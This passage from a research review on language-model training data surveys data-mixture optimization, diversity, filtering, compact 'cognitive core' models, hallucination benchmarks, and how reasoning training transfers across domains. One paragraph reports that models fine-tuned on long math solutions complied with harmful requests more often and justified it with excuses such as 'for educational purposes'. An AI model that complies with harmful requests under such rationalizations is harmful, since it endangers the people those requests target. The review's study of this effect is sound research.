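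An earlier method used far fewer runs. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) trained a proxy with 280 million weights and kept raising the shares of domains where it lagged furthest behind a reference model. They then used the average shares to train a model with 8 billion weights. Its average test accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the Pile's default mixture, and it reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. It predicted text better in every domain, including those whose share had gone down, so text from some domains may have helped with others. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026) show a weakness of the method in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*: the shares swing widely while the proxy trains.

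### Do small models predict large ones?

In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested many of these choices while developing Olmo 3. They trained proxies with 1, 15, 30 and 60 million weights and models with a billion weights on the same mixtures, then compared the ranking of the mixtures at each proxy size with the ranking at a billion weights. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical, was above 0.89 for proxies with 15 million weights or more, but 0.73 for those with 1 million. The lower figure doesn't seem to count against RegMix, because Chen, Murray and colleagues checked its public code and found that its "1 million" models had closer to 15 million weights.

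The number of proxy runs needed grew in proportion to the number of domains. The recommended minimum is 3(m + 1) runs for m domains, which is 75 for the 24 web topics in the main tests. The exponential law predicted results best with at least that many runs, but a different formula did better with 25. The decision trees still fitted poorly with 118 runs. Differences in the number of runs may explain why earlier papers disagreed about which function to use.

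The mixture with the best predicted score did not perform best in practice, which the researchers attribute to errors in the predictions and in the step from small models to large ones. They got better results by adding a penalty for moving too far from the natural mixture, in which each domain's share matches its size.

Developers also keep changing their data, and repeating the whole search each time takes a lot of compute. Chen, Murray and colleagues therefore keep the relative shares of the unchanged domains fixed and treat them as one block. For example, suppose three domains have shares of 25, 25 and 50 percent, and the developer adds a fourth. New proxy runs only have to find the best split between the block and the new domain. If the block gets 40 percent and the new domain gets 60, the final shares are 10, 10, 20 and 60 percent.

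They tested this on five updates that took a corpus from 24 domains to 64. The shortcut improved on the natural mixture by 11.6 percent with 216 proxy runs, while a full search after every update improved on it by 12.2 percent with 832. The shortcut works less well when old and new domains affect the same tests. When they added program code, they also had to reconsider the share of web pages about software, which raised the improvement to 12.0 percent and the total to 272 runs.

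A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee that the best mixture stays best. Yuan and colleagues found that the order of some domains reversed when they used ten times as much data. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes a similar reversal in an earlier generation of the company's models. One mixture was about half code, and the other had much more science and mathematics. Small models predicted held-out science text better after training on the science-heavy mixture. At 23 billion active weights (the weights the model uses for each token), the science-heavy model was ahead at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway through training on 20 trillion tokens.

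Microsoft AI traced the likely cause to two high-quality science sources with low diversity and many near-duplicates. These sources made up 11.8 percent of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3 percent of the other. The company suspects that they helped small models a lot but helped a larger one less. If so, tests on small proxy models will tend to underestimate the value of varied data, because the proxies never train long enough to learn all they can from a repetitive source. This remains a hypothesis, since the mixtures also differed in other ways.

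Researchers have not agreed on how to settle such questions. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) adds model size to the original law, which needs extra runs to predict results for larger models. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compares a new method with four earlier ones and finds it best in every setting. Chen, Miao and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluations among the field's main problems, along with mixtures that don't transfer well to other models, domains or goals.

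### When a small domain runs out

Even a correct prediction may ask for more text than exists. A developer can raise a small domain's share far above its natural level only by repeating its text, as Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) explain in *LinMix*, and repetition brings diminishing returns after a few passes. If a domain has N tokens, the whole training run has R, and the developer allows k passes, the domain's share can be at most

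kN/R.

Suppose 5 billion tokens of encyclopedias are available and a model trains on them at most four times. However useful they are, they can make up at most 2 percent of a run of one trillion tokens and 0.33 percent of a run of six trillion. Longer runs therefore have to draw more of their mixture from plentiful text.

Developers set this limit differently. Chen, Murray and colleagues allow four passes over the data, citing earlier work that found almost no loss of performance up to that point. RegMix limits each domain to 15 times its natural share, and Baniecki and colleagues allow no repetition in their main tests.

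The limit can make a mixture broader for reasons unrelated to the value of variety. When Chen, Murray and colleagues relaxed it, the recommended share of web pages about software development rose and the share about literature fell. They conclude that the mixture had included literature mostly because more useful text had run out.

Baniecki and colleagues found that choosing data for a single test can make the mixture too narrow even for that test. They estimated the value of 24 web topics for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and filled the training budget with the most valuable topics up to their limits. Four topics reached their limits: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult content. They then changed the calculation so that each further token from a topic counted for less than the one before. This added social life, fashion and beauty, games, and industrial topics, and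 the resulting model did better.

### Microsoft's recipe

Microsoft AI used these methods to choose the data mixture for MAI-Thinking-1. It first decided how much each ability should count: 50 percent for coding, 17.5 percent each for mathematics and for other science and engineering, 10 percent for general knowledge and 5 percent for languages other than English. It then trained several thousand small models to look for the mixture with the lowest weighted loss. Because there were hundreds of datasets to balance, it alternated between adjusting shares within a category, such as types of code, and adjusting shares between categories. No dataset could appear more than eight times. It then trained larger models on a few promising mixtures and chose the best. This time, the ranking of the mixtures did not change with scale.

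The final mixture supplied 30 trillion tokens:

| Source | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 54.6% | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 15.8% | 2.17 |
| Other web text | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 5.28 |
| Other PDFs | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| Books and journals | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| Other multilingual text | 1.6% | 0.06 |

Training used the mathematics text more than five times on average but only about half of the remaining web text. If each row counts as one domain, the effective number of domains fell from about 4.9 in the available text to about 4.0 in the final mixture, so optimization made the data narrower. Olmo 3's mixing had broadened its data by the same measure, which suggests that mixture optimization does not inherently broaden data. A further stage of 3.55 trillion tokens was narrower still, with 55 percent code, 35 percent science and mathematics, and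 10 percent everything else.

### Testing variety directly

Mao and Du used RegMix's published runs to partly answer whether variety is useful in itself, which is a separate question from which shares are best for a goal. They fitted a formula with a term for each domain and each pair of domains, to detect when two domains work better together than their separate effects suggest. Several domains that looked weak alone became useful in combination, especially with web text. A developer who tests sources one at a time could therefore discard text that would have helped in a mixture.

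*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that the age of the training text, how it was filtered and where it came from all significantly changed a model's later behavior. Fine-tuning reduced these differences but did not remove them.

*BERnaT* (Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa et al., 2025) compared standard and varied text in Basque. The standard corpus had 1.22 billion words, mostly from news sites, encyclopedias and filtered web pages. The "diverse" corpus had 188 million words from social media and 21 million from older books, many written before Basque had a standard form. On average, 73 percent of the sentences in an older book were non-standard, compared with about 0.1 percent in a Wikipedia article. The researchers trained models of three sizes on the standard corpus, the diverse corpus or both.

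Models trained on both standard and non-standard Basque did better on social media posts, dialects and historical texts than models trained on standard Basque alone, and they did no worse on standard Basque. The advantage was larger when there were few examples for fine-tuning. But only the larger models benefited from the combination, while smaller ones did better when trained on one kind of text. This is another reason small proxy models could undervalue variety.

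The combined corpus was larger than either part, so the comparison doesn't separate variety from volume. The tests also resembled the added text, because both included social media posts and historical writing. The results are good evidence that a model handles informal Basque better after training on some, but weaker evidence that variety prepares it for kinds of text that weren't in its training data.

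In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) held data volume fixed. They used a separate model to turn each document into a list of numbers representing its content, then repeatedly added the documents least like those already chosen. A document scores higher when its kind of content is rarer in the current selection. If one kind makes up half of the selection and another makes up 1 percent, a document purely of the common kind scores about 1/0.5 = 2, and one purely of the rare kind scores about 1/0.01 = 100.

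The researchers chose 40 or 50 percent of a web collection in different ways and trained models with 1.1 billion weights on 60 billion tokens each. The table gives average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests.

| Selection | 50% of the documents | 40% of the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Most varied | 48.17% | 48.91% |
| Random | 47.66% | 47.66% |
| Most like Wikipedia and books | 46.86% | 44.84% |

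Selecting data for variety gained about half a point over random selection at 50 percent and 1.25 points at 40 percent. Selecting text that resembled Wikipedia and books lost 2.8 points at 40 percent, so narrowing the data hurt more than extra variety helped. A random sample of the web is already quite varied, which may be why adding variety made only a small difference.

The small gain is also uneven. At 50 percent, the varied selection was 4.2 points ahead on an easy science test, which accounts for the whole difference in the average. Random selection was slightly ahead on the other six tests combined. It also scored higher on all three tests of everyday physical, social and general common sense, though only by about one point each. These results don't support the idea that more varied text improves common sense.

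### What can a developer leave out?

Filters may remove more text than developers intend. Ma and colleagues studied a popular quality filter that favors text resembling instructions and answers to questions. It removed much of the web's material about code, and models trained on the filtered text were worse at code than models trained on the varied selection. Microsoft could use a filter like that because it also trained its model on a separate supply of code. A developer using only web text might not notice the loss until after training.

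Filtering can also force a developer to choose between a model that recognizes toxic language well and one that produces less of it, according to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*.

A developer may want to remove a hazardous subject even if the model loses some general ability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering pretraining data is a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The exponential law gives a rough estimate of how such a filter should affect general ability. Suppose the hazardous subject makes up 0.1 percent of the tokens and helps with medicine as much as recipes helped with recipes in the earlier example (Aᵢⱼ = 3). Removing it would raise the exponential part of the loss on medicine by only about 0.3 percent.

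That calculation is probably too reassuring. It is based on removing only the hazardous subject, but the results from the quality filter show that neighboring material can be removed too. An average loss can also hide a serious gap, because a model that had lost most of its knowledge of how infections spread could still predict ordinary medical text nearly as well as before. A fair test of filtering therefore needs separate questions on the subjects closest to the one removed.

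### Choosing data without measuring judgment

We can learn much more from these experiments about prediction and test scores than about judgment. Chen, Murray and colleagues choose mixtures using 52 tests of mathematics, code and common sense, and score a model by the probability it gives to the correct answer. That score can improve even if the model gets no better at noticing that a question has no answer. The earlier question about a train's arrival, for example, has no correct answer to which the model could give a probability. Microsoft AI includes conversations between people and AI systems in its tests, but it measures how well the model predicts their text, not whether it would reply sensibly.

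Researchers could add questions with missing premises or unstated constraints to the tests for proxy models. But a proxy with 30 million weights may handle such questions badly whatever its training data, in which case the tests couldn't distinguish between mixtures. Larger models could answer them, but their judgment also depends on the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Microsoft AI considers it prohibitively expensive to run those stages for every candidate mixture, so it has to choose the pretraining data before it can see how the finished model would answer the question about the train.

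## Can a model reason well if it knows little about the world?

A developer might leave many facts out of a model on purpose. Facts take up room in the weights, go out of date and are often easy to look up, so a small model that reasons well and searches for the facts it lacks could be cheaper without being less useful. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called such a model a "cognitive core" in a 2025 post.

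A small model can store only a limited amount of knowledge. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper by the company Pleias and several universities, cites a 2024 estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that a model can store about two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with a billion weights can hold about 250 megabytes, however much text it trains on. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that a model stores one-twentieth as much useful knowledge when its training data contains seven times as much junk as useful text.

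The opposing view is that good reasoning draws on stored knowledge. One argument for this, made by Jackson, Keating and colleagues in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), is that a model must understand a question's context and abbreviations before it can search well. Artificial Analysis' announcement of the work (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP. The user clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, but a model that doesn't know the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence".

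A missing fact can do more harm when nothing in the question points to it. Suppose a man mentions that he takes a statin and asks for a breakfast high in vitamin C. Grapefruit raises the level of some statins in the blood. A model could confirm this in seconds, but if it has never learned that fruit can interfere with medicines, it has no reason to check before suggesting grapefruit.

How far the two views conflict depends on what counts as knowledge. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) separates factual knowledge, which concerns named people, places and things, from domain-general knowledge, such as what an election is or that hospitals have doctors. A compact model might manage without the dates of Barack Obama's presidency, but it would need to know what a president is. By this definition, the fact about grapefruit is domain-general knowledge, but a compact model might still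 lack it because it is specialized.

### Models trained only on old books

One way to study the question is to train a model on text that lacks much of what people now know. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. For comparison, they trained a second model on modern web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computation.

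The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that made no sense from the perspective of 1930 closed about half of that gap, though talkie still did worse on average.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program from examples. They put a few Python functions in the prompt and gave each model 100 attempts at each new problem. Models trained on old text did far worse than models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, but the old-text models improved slowly as they got larger. Their correct solutions were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting every letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus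 sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, though a model with 100 attempts could also find a one-character change by luck.

Comparing the model with its twin doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the old text is also of lower quality. Optical character recognition (OCR) software had to turn scans of every page into text, and it makes many mistakes on old print. In separate tests, models trained on ordinary OCR text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. The old text also covers a different mix of subjects, so the remaining gap in knowledge scores may have several causes.

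Some modern information also got into the training data, because old books can have recent introductions and library records can have the wrong dates. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one can give some details about the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

The later training that turned talkie into a chat model introduced other modern influences. The researchers took the first example answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model from Anthropic, to judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, a smaller version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website.

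This makes even the model's most interesting answers hard to interpret. According to The Decoder's 2026 article on talkie, when asked about the chance of a second world war, the model predicted that none was coming because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Its answer also included warnings of lingering hostility in Europe and possible conflict between China and Japan. A thoughtful person in 1930 could have given the same answer. But a modern model helped shape how talkie answers, and the details talkie had picked up about the war evidently did not change its forecast.

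### Is it common sense or old-fashioned prose?

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter about later training in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's libraries. In its example conversations, every answer uses only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Modern models still wrote some of the questions and helped select the answers.

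The researchers compared the model, before this later training, with talkie and two models trained on modern text: GPT-2 XL (OpenAI, 2019, 1.55 billion weights) and Qwen3-4B (Alibaba, 2025, 4 billion weights). ARC is a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. For the last two columns, Luo and colleagues kept only scenes, such as cooking or fishing, that don't depend on modern life, and had Claude rewrite some of them in the prose of the 1800s. Guessing would score about 25 percent on every test.

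| Model | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag, timeless scenes | HellaSwag, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 55.8% | 35.6% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.4% | 51.6% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Rewriting the scenes reduced Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie from 15 points to less than 2, so much of talkie's apparent lack of common sense was probably unfamiliarity with modern prose. The two models aren't necessarily equal in common sense, because the rewriting could also have changed the difficulty, and talkie has more than three times as many weights as Qwen3-4B.

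The science results are less encouraging. TypewriterLM matches GPT-2 XL on the hard questions, but both score barely better than guessing. Luo and colleagues still take the match as a sign of real reasoning ability. TypewriterLM also does worse than talkie on every test, but it is smaller and trained on less text, so its earlier cutoff date may not be the reason.

Later training can also change how much knowledge a model displays. Talkie correctly dated and explained only 2.9 percent of the historical events before its cutoff prior to this training, and 34.5 percent afterwards. Most of those facts were presumably already in its weights, and it had learned to produce them on request, although conversations with Claude could have added some.

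Talkie's training text covers law, medicine, cooking and politics, so it knows a great deal about the world before 1931. The results suggest that basic language and arithmetic don't depend on modern facts, but they don't show how well a model would reason without broad knowledge of any period.

### Many exercises from a limited set of articles

A developer can restrict facts more directly by writing the training text. Microsoft's phi models were an early attempt. According to *It's All Training*, Microsoft trained phi-1.5 in 2023 mainly on textbooks written by another model. Phi-1.5 had only 1.3 billion weights but matched the test scores of much larger models. All the text followed one pattern, which risked giving the model too little variety, and later phi models went back to including selected web pages.

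Pleias and its partners tried to limit the facts in their SYNTH dataset while varying the exercises. The dataset starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model turns each passage into questions that differ in type, difficulty, style and imagined user. Another uses the passage and a related one to write a chain of reasoning and an answer. This produces about 100 versions of each passage. The dataset also includes exercises in arithmetic, editing, creative writing and answering from supplied documents, for a total of almost 80 billion tokens. The researchers used no web pages and no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

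A test of SYNTH compared three models with 600 million weights, each trained with the same computing budget on a different dataset: SYNTH, the English Wikipedia or educational PDFs. The Wikipedia and PDF models also received some extra training in answering questions, because neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers without it. The SYNTH model was still 16 to 17 points ahead on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points ahead on open questions.

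English Wikipedia covers far more subjects than SYNTH's articles, so the SYNTH model clearly didn't benefit from a wider range of facts. The variety of its exercises may have helped, but it also had much more practice with questions like those in the tests. It did worse than a similar-sized Qwen model on tests that reward broad web knowledge, including the hard ARC questions. The models that wrote the exercises had learned from broad data, so although SYNTH limits which facts its models are trained on, general knowledge can still reach them through how the exercises explain things.

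The researchers measured factual precision by asking models about 500 subjects from SYNTH's articles. Another model split the answers into separate claims and checked each against Wikipedia. Precision is the percentage of claims that the article supports, excluding those it neither supports nor contradicts. The SYNTH model with 600 million weights reached 79.3 percent, compared with 65.7 percent for the similar-sized Qwen3-0.6B and 77.4 percent for Phi-4-mini, which is six times larger.

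That comparison favors SYNTH because its models trained on about 100 versions of those articles. A second test used 600 subjects from articles outside the training data. The largest SYNTH model, which has 13 billion weights but uses about 1 billion for each token, declined to answer for about 67 percent of these subjects, compared with 20 percent of the familiar ones. When it did answer, its precision was 62 percent, compared with 82 percent on the familiar subjects. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many weights per token, declined to answer for 7 percent of the unfamiliar subjects and had a precision of 81 percent.

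The SYNTH model's high rate of abstention probably comes from its training. In a fifth of the exercises for learning facts, the right response was to decline, correct the question or give a hedged answer. As a result, the model often abstained when it lacked knowledge, but not always. When it did make claims about unfamiliar subjects, 38 percent of those that could be checked against Wikipedia were wrong. OLMoE answered far more often and was more accurate, because its web training data covered more of the subjects.

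### The same questions in a renamed world

Old books and artificial exercises don't cleanly separate reasoning from facts, because they also change the style and quality of the text. Gu and colleagues kept the models the same and changed the names in the questions. They took 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and produced two matching sets of documents, one with real names and one in which every named person, place and organization has an invented name of the same kind. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale, so the relations between the names still hold.

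A question requires the same steps in the real world and in a renamed world, where invented names replace the real ones. For example, finding who gave their name to the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born takes two steps, from Reynolds to Vancouver and from Vancouver to George Vancouver. In the renamed world, the question is about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis. A model may remember the real answer, but it can find the invented one only in the documents.

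The researchers define the knowledge advantage as

KA = P(real) − P(renamed),

where P is a model's performance in each world. For questions, they measure performance by how closely the words of the answer match the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without any documents, the six models they tested scored about 20 in the real world and about 0 in the renamed one. This gap of about 20 confirms that the renaming worked, since nobody could know the invented facts.

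When the prompt contained the right documents along with some irrelevant ones, the gap disappeared, and some models did better in the renamed world. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the absence of memorized facts that could distract the model from the text. The result is the best evidence for a cognitive core, because it shows that models can reason about unfamiliar people and places once they have the relevant facts.

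When models had to search for the documents, they again did better with real names than in the renamed world. With a single search, the gap was 4.0 points larger for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 points larger for Gemini 2.0 Flash than without documents. When the models could alternate between reasoning and searching, the gap was 5.2 and 10.3 points smaller, respectively, than without documents, but it didn't close. In the renamed world, the models' searches found fewer of the documents they needed. The search tool, which relied on GPT-5-mini to index the documents, may be partly responsible.

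A navigation task shows how stored facts help a search. An agent has to follow links from one page to another, as in the game played on Wikipedia. When agents could see only the names of the links, success rates were about 30 points higher in the real world for GPT-5-mini and two versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and about 20 points higher for Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. In one case, a model looking for the Brussels area reasoned that Ghent was in Belgium and that its page would probably link to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. Letting GPT-5-mini read the full pages reduced its roughly 30-point gap by 9.3 points.

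Renaming hides facts that a model has already learned but leaves its general knowledge intact. The model may have learned to reason by reading about real places and people, even if it can later apply that skill to a renamed place like Metrovale. So the experiment can't show that a developer could have left those facts out of pretraining without harming the model's reasoning.

### Practice with people who don't exist

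A model can also train on invented worlds. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used programs to generate several kinds of exercise for reinforcement learning. In one, each world has 25 fictional people, with a short article about each person's family, friends and hobbies. A typical question is "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" The prompt contains all 25 articles, and the reward depends only on the final answer.

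After practicing on 10,000 questions about fictional articles, models did better on five sets of multi-step questions about the real world. The articles could not have supplied the answers to these real-world questions. Scores for Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, rose by 56 to 131 percent. The models also improved on fictional questions that needed more steps than any in their training.

Some of the gain may come from learning to write answers in the required format. To check this, Kabra and colleagues trained models with a reward for the format alone and tested them on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The effect depended on the model:

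| Model | Before training | Reward for format only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | 43 |

The researchers conclude that all of the improvement in the Qwen3 models came from better reasoning. This is plausible for the smaller model, which reached 48 after training on invented arithmetic problems. The larger model reached 67, but format training alone had already raised it to 64. Each score is uncertain by about two points, so the larger model's gain in reasoning may have been small.

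The training method also mattered. When Kabra and colleagues instead fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on worked solutions to the same arithmetic problems, both got much better at those problems but scored only 40 and 58 on HotpotQA. Reinforcement learning on real questions of the same kind worked better than training on fictional ones.

These experiments support a limited version of the cognitive core idea, that a model can get better at combining facts without learning new ones. But all of these models started with broad pretraining, which already covered concepts such as "nephew", and the prompts contained the evidence they needed, so they didn't have to find the right article.

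### Measuring gaps and guesses

A compact model must at least recognize when it needs to look something up. Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience to measure both what models know and how often they guess. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. Models get no documents or search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

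Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number of partly correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions. The benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

It runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer to the remaining questions:

i / (p + i + a).

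Suppose two models each get 100 questions and give no partly correct answers:

| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 25 |
| Incorrect | 55 | 15 |
| Abstained | 5 | 60 |
| Omniscience Index | −15 | +10 |
| Hallucination rate | 55/60 = 92% | 15/75 = 20% |

The bold model gets more answers right but has the lower index, because the index subtracts one point for each error. If it subtracted w points instead, the scores would be 40 − 55w and 25 − 15w, which are equal when w is 0.375. So the cautious model is better whenever an error does more than about three-eighths as much harm as a correct answer does good.

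Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the index has a weakness. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, because only three scored above 0.

The results from 2025 show that lacking knowledge and guessing are separate faults. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, got 16 percent of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26 percent. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting got 39 percent right and had a rate of 81 percent. An even clearer comparison is with gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 120 billion weights that OpenAI released for anyone to download. Jackson and colleagues found it about as accurate as Haiku but much more likely to guess instead of declining to answer, and considered it unsuitable for work that depends on facts. It still did well on a combined index of reasoning, coding and other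 tests.

Among models with public weights, larger ones tended to answer more questions correctly, as expected if storing facts takes capacity, but their hallucination rates were not reliably lower. A small model may therefore be able to learn caution even if it can't store many facts, as the SYNTH models also suggest.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page listed GPT-6 Astra first with an index of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67 percent. Its index and accuracy imply that it answered about 24 percent of the questions incorrectly and had a hallucination rate of about 73 percent. Anthropic's best model in the 2025 test, Claude 4.1 Opus, had an accuracy of 36 percent and a hallucination rate of 48 percent. The newer model makes fewer errors overall because it has much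 more knowledge, but it seems to guess more often when it lacks the answer. The questions it still misses may also be more misleading than average.

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion weights, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent. Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported in May that it scored −1 on the index by declining most questions, while other models of its size tended to guess. If both figures still apply, it gets at most about one question in a hundred right. On its own, it would be almost useless for answering factual questions. With a search tool, its caution would be an advantage, because it would look up nearly everything instead of guessing. It would still have to search well, and even much larger models had more trouble searching in the renamed world, without familiar names.

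AA-Omniscience tests only facts that the question asks for. A model can decline to say which year a law took effect because the question identifies the missing fact. But if a man who takes statins asks for a breakfast with vitamin C, his question doesn't mention drug interactions. A model that doesn't know grapefruit interacts with some statins could recommend the fruit, even if its hallucination rate on the benchmark is zero.

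## Does training on mathematics and code improve reasoning elsewhere?

Developers do so much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics and code mainly because such training needs many problems that can be scored automatically with few errors. A program can instantly check the answer to an equation, but not whether legal advice was sound. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scoring rules. In mathematics, the model puts its final answer in a set place, and a program compares it with the correct one, allowing for differences in notation. In programming, a computer runs the model's code and gives a reward only if it passes every test. Science questions often have open-ended answers, so the researchers used a small language model to judge whether each answer matched the reference answer.

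They collected problems in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (predicting what a piece of code does without running it). They kept 54,400 mathematics problems but only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions, partly because the science answers were harder to check reliably. Mathematics and code made up almost four-fifths of the collection, even though they aimed to cover more domains.

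If training on mathematics and code improved reasoning in general, concentrating on them would do little harm. Researchers have tested this repeatedly since 2025, with conflicting results.

### Puzzles that helped with other problems

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest gains. The researchers wrote more than 100 problem generators in categories such as algebra, geometry, logic and games. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, by reinforcement learning on one category and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised its score in algebra from 24 to 53 percent and in geometry from 1 to 23 percent. Training on games raised its algebra score to 46 percent. But its score on ARC puzzles fell by about two points, from 6.5 percent, after training on algebra or games.

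The model also improved on problems that the generators had not produced. After practice on algebra, arithmetic and geometry, its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 48.5 to 58.2 percent. The same practice raised the score of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only from 45.1 to 46.2 percent. So the benefit depended on the model, even within mathematics.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a single game, Countdown, transferred to other tasks. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. With 2, 5 and 7 and a target of 33, a player might try 2 × 5 + 7, see that 17 is too low, and then find 5 × 7 − 2. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 20,000 of these puzzles, using long solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that included its false starts and checks.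 The table gives scores in percent before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.7 → 41.7 | 12.0 → 26.0 | 1.7 → 2.3 |
| Programming | 37.5 → 43.8 | 29.1 → 32.8 | 17.6 → 22.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 44.1 → 53.0 | 39.7 → 41.6 | 20.9 → 25.3 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8 → 65.4 | 55.2 → 56.6 | 34.3 → 47.5 |
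| Following instructions | 64.2 → 61.3 | 54.8 → 52.3 | 51.1 → 39.6 |

Countdown contains almost no mathematical knowledge, so Ren and colleagues think the models learned to search by trying, checking and going back. Another of their experiments supports this. Qwen3-14B reached only 17.0 percent on AIME after fine-tuning on 20,000 varied mathematics problems whose solutions left out the search, but 66.0 percent when the solutions included it. The varied problems therefore helped a lot, but only when their solutions showed the search.

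Ren and colleagues argue that a model must already be capable to benefit. The Countdown results don't show a simple advantage for stronger models. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but weaker than Qwen3-14B, gained almost nothing in mathematics, but it gained 13 points on broad knowledge, more than either Qwen model. Better evidence comes from four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, which they fine-tuned on the long mathematics solutions. The largest improved broadly, the middle two improved less, and the smallest gained little or got worse on every test. The smallest kept writing very long answers, which suggests that it copied the length of the solutions without the method.

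In these runs, the result also depended on how long the model had trained. On several tests outside mathematics, scores first fell, then rose above their starting level. Ren and colleagues found limited transfer after one pass through the solutions, as earlier researchers had, but broad gains after eight. With the number of training steps and the batch size fixed, repetition mattered more than variety. Eight passes through 2,500 solutions gave 59.9 percent on GPQA, compared with 46.8 percent for one pass through 20,000.

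Persistence learned from mathematics can be unwelcome in other tasks. After training on the long mathematics solutions, the models complied with harmful requests much more often, and their reasoning frequently included excuses such as "for educational purposes". Training on the same questions and final solutions, without the search that led to them, increased compliance much less.

### From mathematics to law and medicine

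All of these exercises have one right answer and exact steps for reaching it. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also tested models on law, finance and medicine, where a model may have to interpret a long document or weigh conflicting evidence. Such work is closer to what this report calls judgment, although the tests still have answer keys.

The first comparison was between 18 public models and their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains covered by a model's reinforcement learning and fell by 3.2 points in others. Results in those other domains varied widely. Six models improved and twelve got worse, three of them by more than 20 points. The models trained this way on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 points on the group of tests that included law, finance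 and medicine.

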